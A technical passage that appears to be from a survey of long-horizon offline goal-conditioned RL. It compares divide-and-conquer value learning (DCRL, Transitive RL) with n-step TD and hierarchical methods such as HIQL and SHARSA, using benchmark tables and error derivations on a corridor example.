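| Task | Contrastive | Distance regression | $n$-step TD | Transitive RL | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 62 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 93 | 42 |
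| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 1 | 47 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 37 | 53 | 51 | 87 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 22 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 37 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 17 | 33 | 49 | 45 | 64 | 55 |

The average combines opposite results on two groups of tasks. On the maze and the puzzles, DCRL averages 93% and SHARSA 62%. On the cubes, DCRL averages 21% and SHARSA 45%, although the cube tasks are shorter than the maze. Jeon and Lee conclude that a task's length isn't the only thing that makes it hard.

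The $n$-step column is the fairest control because it uses the same $n$ as DCRL's propagation loss (100 for the maze and puzzles, 25 for the cubes). DCRL depends heavily on $n$. With $n = 1$ it scored 0% in the maze and 20% on the smaller puzzle, the same as one-step TD, while Transitive RL with the same added loss scored 8% and 82%. So DCRL requires tuning $n$, which Transitive RL had made unnecessary, and with $n = 100$ it relies on the recorded agent moving well for 100 steps at a time.

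### Which parts of DCRL matter

Jeon and Lee tested variants in the giant humanoid maze:

| Variant | Success |
|---|---|
| DCRL | 93 |
| Random split points instead of midpoints | 92 |
| Long segments before short ones | 18 |
| Stages of increasing length | 28 to 39 |
| Transitive RL | 52 to 54 |

(Transitive RL scores 79% in the earlier comparison on the same maze. The gap between it and DCRL may therefore be 14 points instead of about 40.)

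Reversing the order while keeping the same tree and losses cuts success from 93% to 18%. Random splits do as well as midpoint splits, though they train more slowly, so balance hardly matters.

DCRL averaged 68% on ten standard environments. The average fell to 39% without the recursion and to 45% without the propagation loss. Taking the maximum over ten possible split points gave 62%, which fits the argument that a maximum adds bias. The variant without recursion also sampled segment lengths differently, so it isolates the order of training less cleanly than the reversal does.

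It isn't obvious why the order matters so much, because each batch takes about eight samples from a tree, and the top three levels of a tree contain only seven segments, so a long segment and its halves often train in the same batch. Once the 128 trees are no longer synchronized, a batch also contains about the same mix of lengths in either order. Jeon and Lee's explanation is that in reverse order, a long segment learns from halves that haven't yet had their update. If that is right, one recent update on the same stretch of trajectory makes a large difference.

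Training in stages did badly, perhaps because each stage contained only one band of lengths and the network could lose what it had learned about shorter ones. Stages do work in a related setting without value functions. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on chains of school mathematics problems, each requiring the previous answer, with a reward only for the final answer. Growing the chains from one problem to five raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on five-problem chains did not improve long-horizon performance. They attribute this to almost no attempt at a long chain earning a reward at first, which is a different difficulty from bootstrapping on wrong values.

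### Whether fewer levels mean less error

The usual argument for divide and conquer is that a goal $T$ steps away needs about $T$ one-step updates but only about $\log_2 T$ merges in sequence. *GTRL* (2026), a follow-up that combines divide-and-conquer values with TD learning, gives the same argument but notes that this is the best case. For random splits, Park and colleagues prove a bound of $\log T/\log(4/3)$, or 24 levels for the corridor instead of ten. Their recursion always follows the half with the larger expected number of levels. Jeon and Lee reach the same logarithmic order for the whole tree, but show that an unlucky series of random splits can produce about $T$ levels.

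The number of levels isn't the number of errors. Write the values as distances, so that a merge adds two estimates, and let each merge add an error $\epsilon$. If single steps are exact, the error over a length $L$ obeys

$$E(L) = 2E(L/2) + \epsilon, \qquad E(1) = 0,$$

which gives $E(L) = (L-1)\,\epsilon$. The tree has ten levels, but it also has 999 merges, and each contributes its error to the total. A chain of one-step updates gives the same sum. Independent random errors add up equally in both as well, to about $32\sigma$ for the corridor.

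The tree does better than the chain if errors grow with distance. Suppose every update overestimates its distance by 0.1%. In the tree, a 1,000-step estimate passes through ten levels and becomes $1{,}000 \times 1.001^{10} \approx 1{,}010$. In the chain, the first errors pass through up to 1,000 further updates, and the estimate grows to about 1,719.

| Error that each update adds | One-step chain: total error | Balanced tree: total error |
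|---|---|---|
| 0.1 steps | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 steps times the square root of the distance | 211 | 23 |
| 0.1% of the estimate | 719 | 10 |

The middle row may be closest to practice. If binary cross-entropy leaves the same loss at every distance, the error in steps grows roughly with the square root of the distance at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the error in the values is uniform instead, the error in steps grows by a factor of only 2.7 between the goal and the start of the corridor, which is nearer to the first row. So the size of the tree's advantage depends on how the network's errors vary with distance, which can't be found by counting levels.

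Jeon and Lee assume that the error of an estimate is at most $\epsilon$ plus $\zeta$ times the sum of the errors in the estimates it uses, where $\zeta = 1$ if the method doesn't select optimistic candidates. If values within $n$ steps are known, both $n$-step TD and DCRL have an error bound of order $\epsilon H/n$ at distance $H$. They note that this bound doesn't distinguish the two methods. It does distinguish DCRL from Transitive RL, whose expectile makes $\zeta$ larger than 1. At $\zeta = 1.1$, a ten-level tree has a bound of about $2{,}200\,\epsilon$ instead of $1{,}023\,\epsilon$, and deeper random trees have much worse bounds.

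Their remaining argument for depth is speed, since information from single steps reaches long distances in fewer stages. With a lagging target network, the corridor's ten-level tree would need about 2,000 updates, while the one-step chain would need 200,000. The gap is much smaller when the chain uses long targets. At $n = 100$, the corridor takes 9 bootstrapped updates in sequence with $n$-step TD and 4 with DCRL.

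### DCRL on the combination lock

Jeon and Lee tested the argument on their many-goal version of the combination lock, with 256 to 2,048 states. They trained every method for 5 million updates and measured the average error over goals at least half the lock's length away.

At the longest lengths, Transitive RL had the largest error. Adding 64-step updates reduced it a lot, and lowering the expectile from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced it further, to about the level of 64-step TD. DCRL's error was the lowest and stayed nearly flat as the lock grew. The improvement from lowering the expectile supports the claim that optimistic selection adds error, because every split point on the lock is equally good and an expectile above 0.5 can only favour noise.

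The most informative comparison kept DCRL's midpoint merges and changed only the order of training:

| Lock length | DCRL | Same merges, random order | 64-step TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.78 | 1.61 | |
| 2,048 | nearly unchanged | 9.14 | 9.10 |

With 2,048 states, merging segments in random order did no better than 64-step TD, even though the merges form a tree with 5 levels and TD forms a chain with 31 links. Having fewer levels therefore didn't help by itself. Training the short segments first did help, but only beyond about 1,000 states. Slow propagation through the lagging network can't explain the TD result either, because propagating values across 31 links would take only about 6,200 of the 5 million updates.

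The errors are also small relative to the distances. The tested goals are about 1,365 steps away on average, so an error of 9 steps is 0.7%. The test used squared error on distances, involved no policy, and ran each comparison of order on only three random seeds. It is good evidence that DCRL accumulates less error, but weaker evidence about why it performs better on robots. On the benchmark tasks, the expectile setting that mattered on the lock made no consistent difference to Transitive RL with added $n$-step updates.

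### When outcomes are random

Divide-and-conquer methods assume that an action always has the same result. Jeon and Lee note that the product rule fails otherwise, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose that a step from $s$ leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and that one more step from either reaches the goal. The goal is always two steps away, so its value from $s$ is $\gamma^2$. But the value of reaching A from $s$ is $\gamma/2$, so the product rule gives the route through A a value of $\gamma^2/2$.

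The training rules can also err in the other direction. Transitive RL and DCRL set the value of every recorded single step to $\gamma$, however rarely the action leads to the recorded next state. The risky jump that succeeds once in 100 tries would look as reliable as a normal step, as it does in distance regression, and merging would carry this value into every longer segment that contains a successful jump.

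OGBench's simulators are largely deterministic, so its results provide little evidence about this weakness. Park and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can learn unbiased values when outcomes are random, and whether it can work for rewards other than reaching a goal.

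## Extracting the policy through nearby subgoals

The repairs so far change how the value function learns. Another option is to keep the noisy value function and use it only for easier comparisons. From the start of the corridor, a flat policy has to tell apart two positions that are 2 steps apart and 1,000 steps from the goal. This would be much easier if the positions were 64 steps apart, or if they were neighbours and the goal were close. A hierarchical policy makes only these easier comparisons. An upper policy picks a subgoal about $k$ steps away, and a lower policy picks an action that leads to it.

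### HIQL's two objectives

HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning) trains one value function $V$ with the action-free variant of IQL and extracts both policies from it by advantage-weighted regression. The upper policy $\pi^h$ learns to reproduce the state that the recorded agent reached $k$ steps later, with more weight on states that are closer to the goal:

$$\max_{\pi^h}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\left(V(s_{t+k},g)-V(s_t,g)\right)}\log \pi^h(s_{t+k}\mid s_t,g)\right].$$

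The lower policy $\pi^\ell$ does the same for actions, with the later state as its goal:

$$\max_{\pi^\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\left(V(s_{t+1},s_{t+k})-V(s_t,s_{t+k})\right)}\log \pi^\ell(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+k})\right].$$

The lower policy therefore never uses the value of a distant goal. At the start of the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\alpha = 1$, a flat policy weights a recorded step to the right 2.1 times as heavily as a step to the left. For the lower policy, with a subgoal 32 steps ahead, the ratio is 6.9. For the upper policy, the subgoals 32 steps ahead and 32 steps behind differ in value by 23.5, so the ratio is $e^{23.5}$, or about 16 billion. The two levels need different settings of $\alpha$ here, and Ahn and colleagues write HIQL's objectives with a separate $\alpha$ for each level.

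Only the lower policy needs recorded actions. When Park and colleagues removed the action labels from three quarters of the trajectories, success in a large ant maze stayed at about 88%. In a larger maze, it fell from 53% to 38%. During a run, the agent queries both policies at every step. Keeping the same subgoal for several steps made no significant difference.

### Deriving the error bound

*HIQL* (Park et al.) uses the corridor with no discounting, where each state's learned value has an independent random error proportional to the state's distance from the goal. A flat policy $T$ steps from the goal goes the wrong way with probability $\Phi\big(-\sqrt2/(\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1})\big)$.

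The upper policy compares the positions $k$ steps ahead and $k$ steps behind, which are $T-k$ and $T+k$ steps from the goal. Their true values differ by $2k$. The errors are independent, so the variance of the error in the difference is

$$\sigma^2\left[(T-k)^2+(T+k)^2\right] = 2\sigma^2(T^2+k^2).$$

Dividing the signal by the spread gives the probability of a subgoal in the wrong direction:

$$p_h = \Phi\left(-\frac{2k}{\sigma\sqrt{2(T^2+k^2)}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right).$$

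This is the flat policy's formula with $T/k$ in place of $T$. The lower policy faces an ordinary flat problem with a goal $k$ steps away, so it steps away from its subgoal with probability

$$p_\ell = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right).$$

The agent can go the wrong way only if at least one of the two policies makes a mistake, so the probability of a wrong action is at most $p_h + p_\ell$. With the goal 1,000 steps away and $\sigma = 0.02$:

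| Subgoal distance $k$ | Wrong subgoal | Step away from the subgoal | Bound on wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | about 0 | 47% |
| 10 | 24% | about 0 | 24% |
| 25 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 100 | about 0 | 24% | 24% |

The small mismatch in the row for 32 comes from rounding. The first row also gives the flat policy's error rate. Replacing $k$ with $T/k$ swaps the two error terms, so the best compromise here is $k = \sqrt T$, about 32 for a goal 1,000 steps away.

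Even 2.5% is a lot for an agent that acts greedily on fixed values, because any position where the policy points the wrong way can trap it. With $k = 32$, the policies point the wrong way at about 15 of the corridor's 1,000 positions, compared with 395 for the flat policy. A trained policy network may smooth over isolated errors, but the model doesn't include that effect.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, each of the two policies is wrong about 33% of the time at $k = 32$. The bound is then 65%, which is no guarantee at all, since guessing would be wrong half of the time. The bound is loose because it ignores the case in which both policies are wrong. If the subgoal lies behind the agent and the agent steps away from it, it moves towards the goal. Zhang and colleagues give the exact probability,

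$$p_\ell + (1-2p_\ell)\,p_h,$$

which is 44% in this example. The flat policy is wrong 49% of the time, so the hierarchy still helps, but only slightly.

A third level would help more. If the top policy picks a point 100 steps away, the middle one a point 10 steps away and the bottom one an action, each level has the same error as a flat policy 10 steps from its goal. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 8% per level and 20% overall. HIQL has only two levels, and *Horizon Reduction* lists finding a simple, scalable way to go beyond two as an open problem.

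### If neighbouring values share their errors

The derivation depends on independent errors, and one-step TD learning tends to give neighbouring positions similar errors. An earlier example had each update add an independent error with a spread of 0.63, so that most of the accumulated error cancelled between neighbours. The next table applies the same model to subgoals 32 steps away, with the goal 1,000 steps away:

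| Discount factor | Flat policy: wrong action | With subgoals: wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% |

Without discounting, subgoals don't help, because the flat policy's comparison is already as reliable as the lower policy's. At $\gamma = 0.999$ they help a great deal. The lower policy works close to its subgoal, where discounting barely shrinks the action gap, and the upper policy compares positions far enough apart to give a clear signal.

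At $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values of the two candidate subgoals differ by 0.003, while the error in that difference has a spread of about 4. The upper policy therefore chooses at random, and the lower policy follows it. For a goal 300 steps away at the same discount factor, subgoals still cut the share of wrong actions from 46% to 26%. Subgoals thus let a given discount factor work for more distant goals, but they can't help once the error also hides the difference between the subgoals' values.

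### HIQL's results in 2023

HIQL's first tests used ant mazes from the older D4RL benchmark, an "ultra" maze twice as large as any in D4RL, and the image-based Procgen mazes. The table shows success rates in percent. "One-step subgoals" refers to POR, a method whose upper policy predicts only the next state.

| Task | Flat IQL | One-step subgoals | Hierarchical imitation | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
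| Large ant maze | 50.7 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 88.2 |
| Ultra ant maze | 21.6 | 29.8 | 39.4 | 52.9 |
| Procgen, 500 training mazes, tested on new ones | 49.5 | 53.8 | 11.2 | 64.5 |
| Procgen, 1,000 training mazes, tested on new ones | 60.0 | 69.8 | 14.5 | 78.2 |

Using two policies was not enough by itself. With one-step subgoals, they did about as well as flat IQL in the large ant maze, and for distant goals in new Procgen mazes they chose the correct action no more often. The subgoal has to be some distance away for its value to be distinguishable from the noise.

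The value function's contribution is less clear in the ant mazes, where hierarchical imitation, which uses no values, beat flat IQL. In the ultra maze, HIQL's lead over hierarchical imitation was smaller than the spread between training runs. On a second ultra dataset, HIQL scored 39.2% and imitation 38.2%, although a version of HIQL that predicted whole states instead of compressed codes reached 56.0%. The values were essential in Procgen, where imitation nearly failed.

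These were the best results reported for the large and ultra ant mazes at the time, but HIQL nearly failed on several of the newer OGBench tasks. Ahn and colleagues traced those failures to the upper policy and corrected much of the problem with option-aware values. HIQL's subgoals shorten the distance over which the lower policy has to act, but its value function still learns through a full chain of one-step updates.

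### SHARSA: shortening both chains

In *Horizon Reduction*, Park and colleagues distinguish the value horizon (the bootstrap depth) from the policy horizon (the distance over which one policy has to map goals to actions). Multi-step targets shorten the value horizon, HIQL shortens the policy horizon, and their own method, SHARSA, shortens both.

SHARSA first trains two imitation policies with flow matching. The upper one proposes states that the recorded agent reached $n$ steps later, and the lower one reproduces the recorded action given such a state. SHARSA then learns values for subgoals, treating the subgoal $s_{t+n}$ as if it were an action:

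$$Q^h(s_t,s_{t+n},g) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_{t+i},g)+\gamma^n V^h(s_{t+n},g), \qquad V^h(s_t,g)\;\leftarrow\;\bar Q^h(s_t,s_{t+n},g).$$

Both updates use binary cross-entropy. They contain no maximum or expectile, so, like SARSA, they estimate the value of the recorded behaviour. The name SHARSA stands for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action. During a run, the agent repeats three steps:

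1. Sample 32 subgoals from the upper imitation policy.
2. Keep the one with the highest $Q^h$.
3. Sample an action from the lower imitation policy, given that subgoal.

Park and colleagues set $n = 50$ for the cubes and the humanoid and $n = 25$ for the puzzles. In the corridor, $n = 50$ leaves a chain of 20 value updates.

A lower policy that only imitates also moves towards subgoals at the recorded agent's pace. Suppose the recorded agent moved at random. After 50 steps it was typically 7 positions from its start, and the best of 32 proposed subgoals is about 15 positions to the right. An agent that imitates the recorded steps towards such a subgoal goes right about 65% of the time, so it needs about 3,400 steps to cover the corridor. A second version, double SHARSA, also learns values for the lower level and picks the best of 32 actions, so with accurate values it would go right every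 time.

### What the billion-transition study shows

Park and colleagues compared these methods on their four hardest tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent with a billion transitions, or 100 million for the humanoid. "Flat" means SAC+BC.

| Task | Flat, one-step | Flat, $n$-step | Hierarchical imitation | HIQL | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
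| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 5 | 10 | 96 | 98 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 71 | 72 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 76 | 53 | 68 |

Hierarchical imitation and SHARSA make the cleanest comparison because they use the same kinds of upper and lower policy, and SHARSA only adds a value-based choice among the proposed subgoals. That choice raised success from 5% to 96% on the smaller puzzle but made no improvement on the cubes. SHARSA reached one of the five cube goals 99% of the time and almost never reached the others, while imitation was less reliable on that goal and had some success on two more. SHARSA did better on the cubes with a tenth of the data, reaching 36% success with 100 million transitions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that performance doesn't always rise with more data.

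The cube tasks are still the best evidence for subgoals, because every flat method in the study scored zero on them. In the giant humanoid maze, by contrast, the flat policy with $n$-step targets beat every hierarchical one. Even there, HIQL scored 76% and flat IQL 17%, although both learn from one-step targets.

SHARSA beat HIQL by a wide margin on the puzzles, but the two methods differ in more than the length of the value chain. SHARSA picks subgoals by ranking samples, while HIQL uses weighted regression, and they use different kinds of policy network. Ranking also did better on the puzzles than methods that follow the gradient of $Q^h$, so the extraction method probably accounts for some of SHARSA's success there. Replacing SHARSA's value learning with IQL, at expectiles of 0.7 or 0.9, did not help.

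### Choosing subgoals without a value estimate

Diffusion subgoal planning, by Zhang and colleagues, removes the value function from the upper policy. It trains a flow-matching model on the states that the recorded agent reached $k$ steps after a given state. As in a flow critic, the network learns the direction from random noise to a training example, which in this case is a recorded subgoal. Following these directions from fresh noise produces a new subgoal.

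The network learns two versions of the direction, one with the final goal as input and one without it. The difference between them reflects how the goal changes the recorded agent's likely destination. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, amplifies this difference by a chosen factor when the model generates a subgoal. The lower policy is still a separate network that chooses actions to reach the subgoal.

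Their analysis uses the corridor again. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the generator proposes a subgoal in the wrong direction. The probability of a wrong action is then $p_\ell + (1-2p_\ell)\,\epsilon$, the same as HIQL's with $\epsilon$ in place of $p_h$. If subgoals are equally far away in both methods, the generator leads to fewer wrong actions exactly when $\epsilon < p_h$. Since $p_h$ approaches 50% as the goal gets farther away, a generator with a fixed error rate below 50% does better than HIQL once the goal is far enough away. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $k = 32$, a generator that is wrong 2.3% of the time does better only for goals more than about 1,130 steps away.

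Zhang and colleagues note that $\epsilon$ may rise with distance or with poor data coverage. For example, suppose that the recorded agent in the corridor moved at random, and that training pairs a state with a goal 32 positions to the right, which the agent reached 1,000 steps later. After the first 32 steps, the agent had moved only about one position to the right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so about 43% of the generated subgoals would lie to the left of the starting state. A guidance factor of 5 shifts the average to five positions to the right and lowers that share to 18%. If the recorded agent had walked straight to its destinations, nearly every generated subgoal would lie to the right. Zhou and colleagues found the same loss of information with distance for actions.

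Bayes' rule also shows that the method still uses a kind of value estimate. For a subgoal $w$,

$$\frac{p(w\mid s,g)}{p(w\mid s)} = \frac{p(g\mid s,w)}{p(g\mid s)}.$$

Guidance exaggerates the left side. The right side measures how much more often the recorded agent went on to $g$ after passing through $w$, which is close to what contrastive reinforcement learning estimates. The generator doesn't bootstrap, so it accumulates no error along a chain of updates. But it is biased toward routes that the recorded agent often completed, which may not be the shortest.

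Diffusion subgoal planning outperformed earlier methods on a range of navigation and manipulation tasks, with the largest gains in mazes that need several subgoals in a row. In the giant ant maze, HIQL's subgoals often got stuck at local peaks of the value function or ran into walls, while the diffusion planner's followed the corridors. That comparison is visual and covers only one environment. In OGBench's data, the robots walk fairly directly between random places, which probably suits a method that copies recorded subgoals.

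### Flat policies with short-range teachers

A hierarchical agent must produce a subgoal at every step, which is hard when states are images or have many dimensions. Some methods use subgoals only during training and produce a single flat policy.

Subgoal advantage-weighted bootstrapping, which Zhou and Kao introduced in 2025, first trains a policy $\pi^{\text{sub}}$ on nearby goals. It then trains a flat policy $\pi$ for distant goals with an added term that pulls it towards this teacher:

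$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\left(V(w,g)-V(s,g)\right)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{sub}}(\cdot\mid s,w)\big)\right].$$

Here $w$ is a state that the recorded agent visited a little later, and it serves as the subgoal. The flat policy should do for the distant goal what the teacher would do for the subgoal, with more weight on subgoals that bring the agent closer to the goal. At the start of the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a subgoal 32 steps ahead gets about ten times the weight of one 32 steps behind. Ordinary advantage-weighted regression with the same $\alpha$ would favour a step to the right by only 8%. The dataset supplies the subgoals, so no network has to generate them. The weights still come from long-range values, so the flat policy would learn to move in the wrong direction if those values were badly ordered.

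Zhou and colleagues extended this approach with Sobolev bootstrapping to restore the sensitivity to the goal that policies lose when they train on distant goals. It trains the flat policy to match its short-range teacher's derivatives as well as its actions. The important derivative is the state Jacobian, which measures how the policy's average action changes when the state changes slightly.

Matching a derivative with respect to the *state* can restore the student's sensitivity to the *goal*, and the corridor suggests why. The teacher's action flips from right to left as the agent passes its subgoal, so moving the agent one position to the right has the same effect on that action as moving the subgoal one position to the left. A student can match how the teacher's action changes with position only if its own action depends on where the goal is. Zhou and colleagues found that constraining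 the state Jacobian also increased sensitivity to the goal. They attribute this to the constraint stopping the network from settling on a shortcut that uses only the state.

A simpler remedy, a penalty on the size of the state Jacobian, gave modest gains on easy tasks but failed on tasks with several objects, where the right amount of sensitivity depends on the situation. Sobolev bootstrapping improved results across a set of 16 locomotion and manipulation environments, with especially large gains on manipulation tasks that combine several objects. The student still has only one network for all distances, so unlike a lower policy, it has to store the whole layout of a maze.

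### Unreachable subgoals and the choice of distance

An upper policy can propose a state that the agent can't reach. One cause is averaging. Suppose half of the recorded agents at a fork went left and half went right, and the upper policy is a Gaussian with a fixed spread. If both routes have the same weight, the best fit puts the mean halfway between them, which may be inside a wall. SHARSA and diffusion subgoal planning avoid this by using flow matching for the upper policy. Both can still propose a state that the recorded agent could reach but the new one can't, for example because the recorded agent was already moving fast.

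The upper policy's mistakes also do more harm than a single wrong action, since a capable lower policy will carry them out. This helps explain why correct subgoals made such a large difference in Ahn and colleagues' test. If the long-range values are badly out of order, shortening the value chain should therefore come before adding a hierarchy.

Published subgoal distances vary widely. *HIQL* tested values from 1 to 100 on the ant mazes and two manipulation tasks. Distances of 25 to 50 generally worked best, and performance dropped badly only at 5 or less. For Procgen, where each action moves the agent a whole cell, *HIQL* used 3, while Ahn and colleagues used 100 for the humanoid. The $\sqrt T$ rule gives 32 steps for a task of 1,000 steps and 55 for one of 3,000, which is the right order of magnitude. The rule assumes that errors are independent and proportional to distance, so it is only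 a starting point.

Two measurements can replace the rule for choosing a subgoal distance. The first is the lower policy's success rate at reaching recorded states 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps ahead, which shows how far ahead it can reliably reach. The second is the order-consistency ratio of the long-range values at the same spacings, which normally rises as the compared states get farther apart. Both should be high at the chosen distance. If no distance meets this condition, the lower policy needs more training on nearby goals, or the value function needs a shorter chain of bootstrapped updates.
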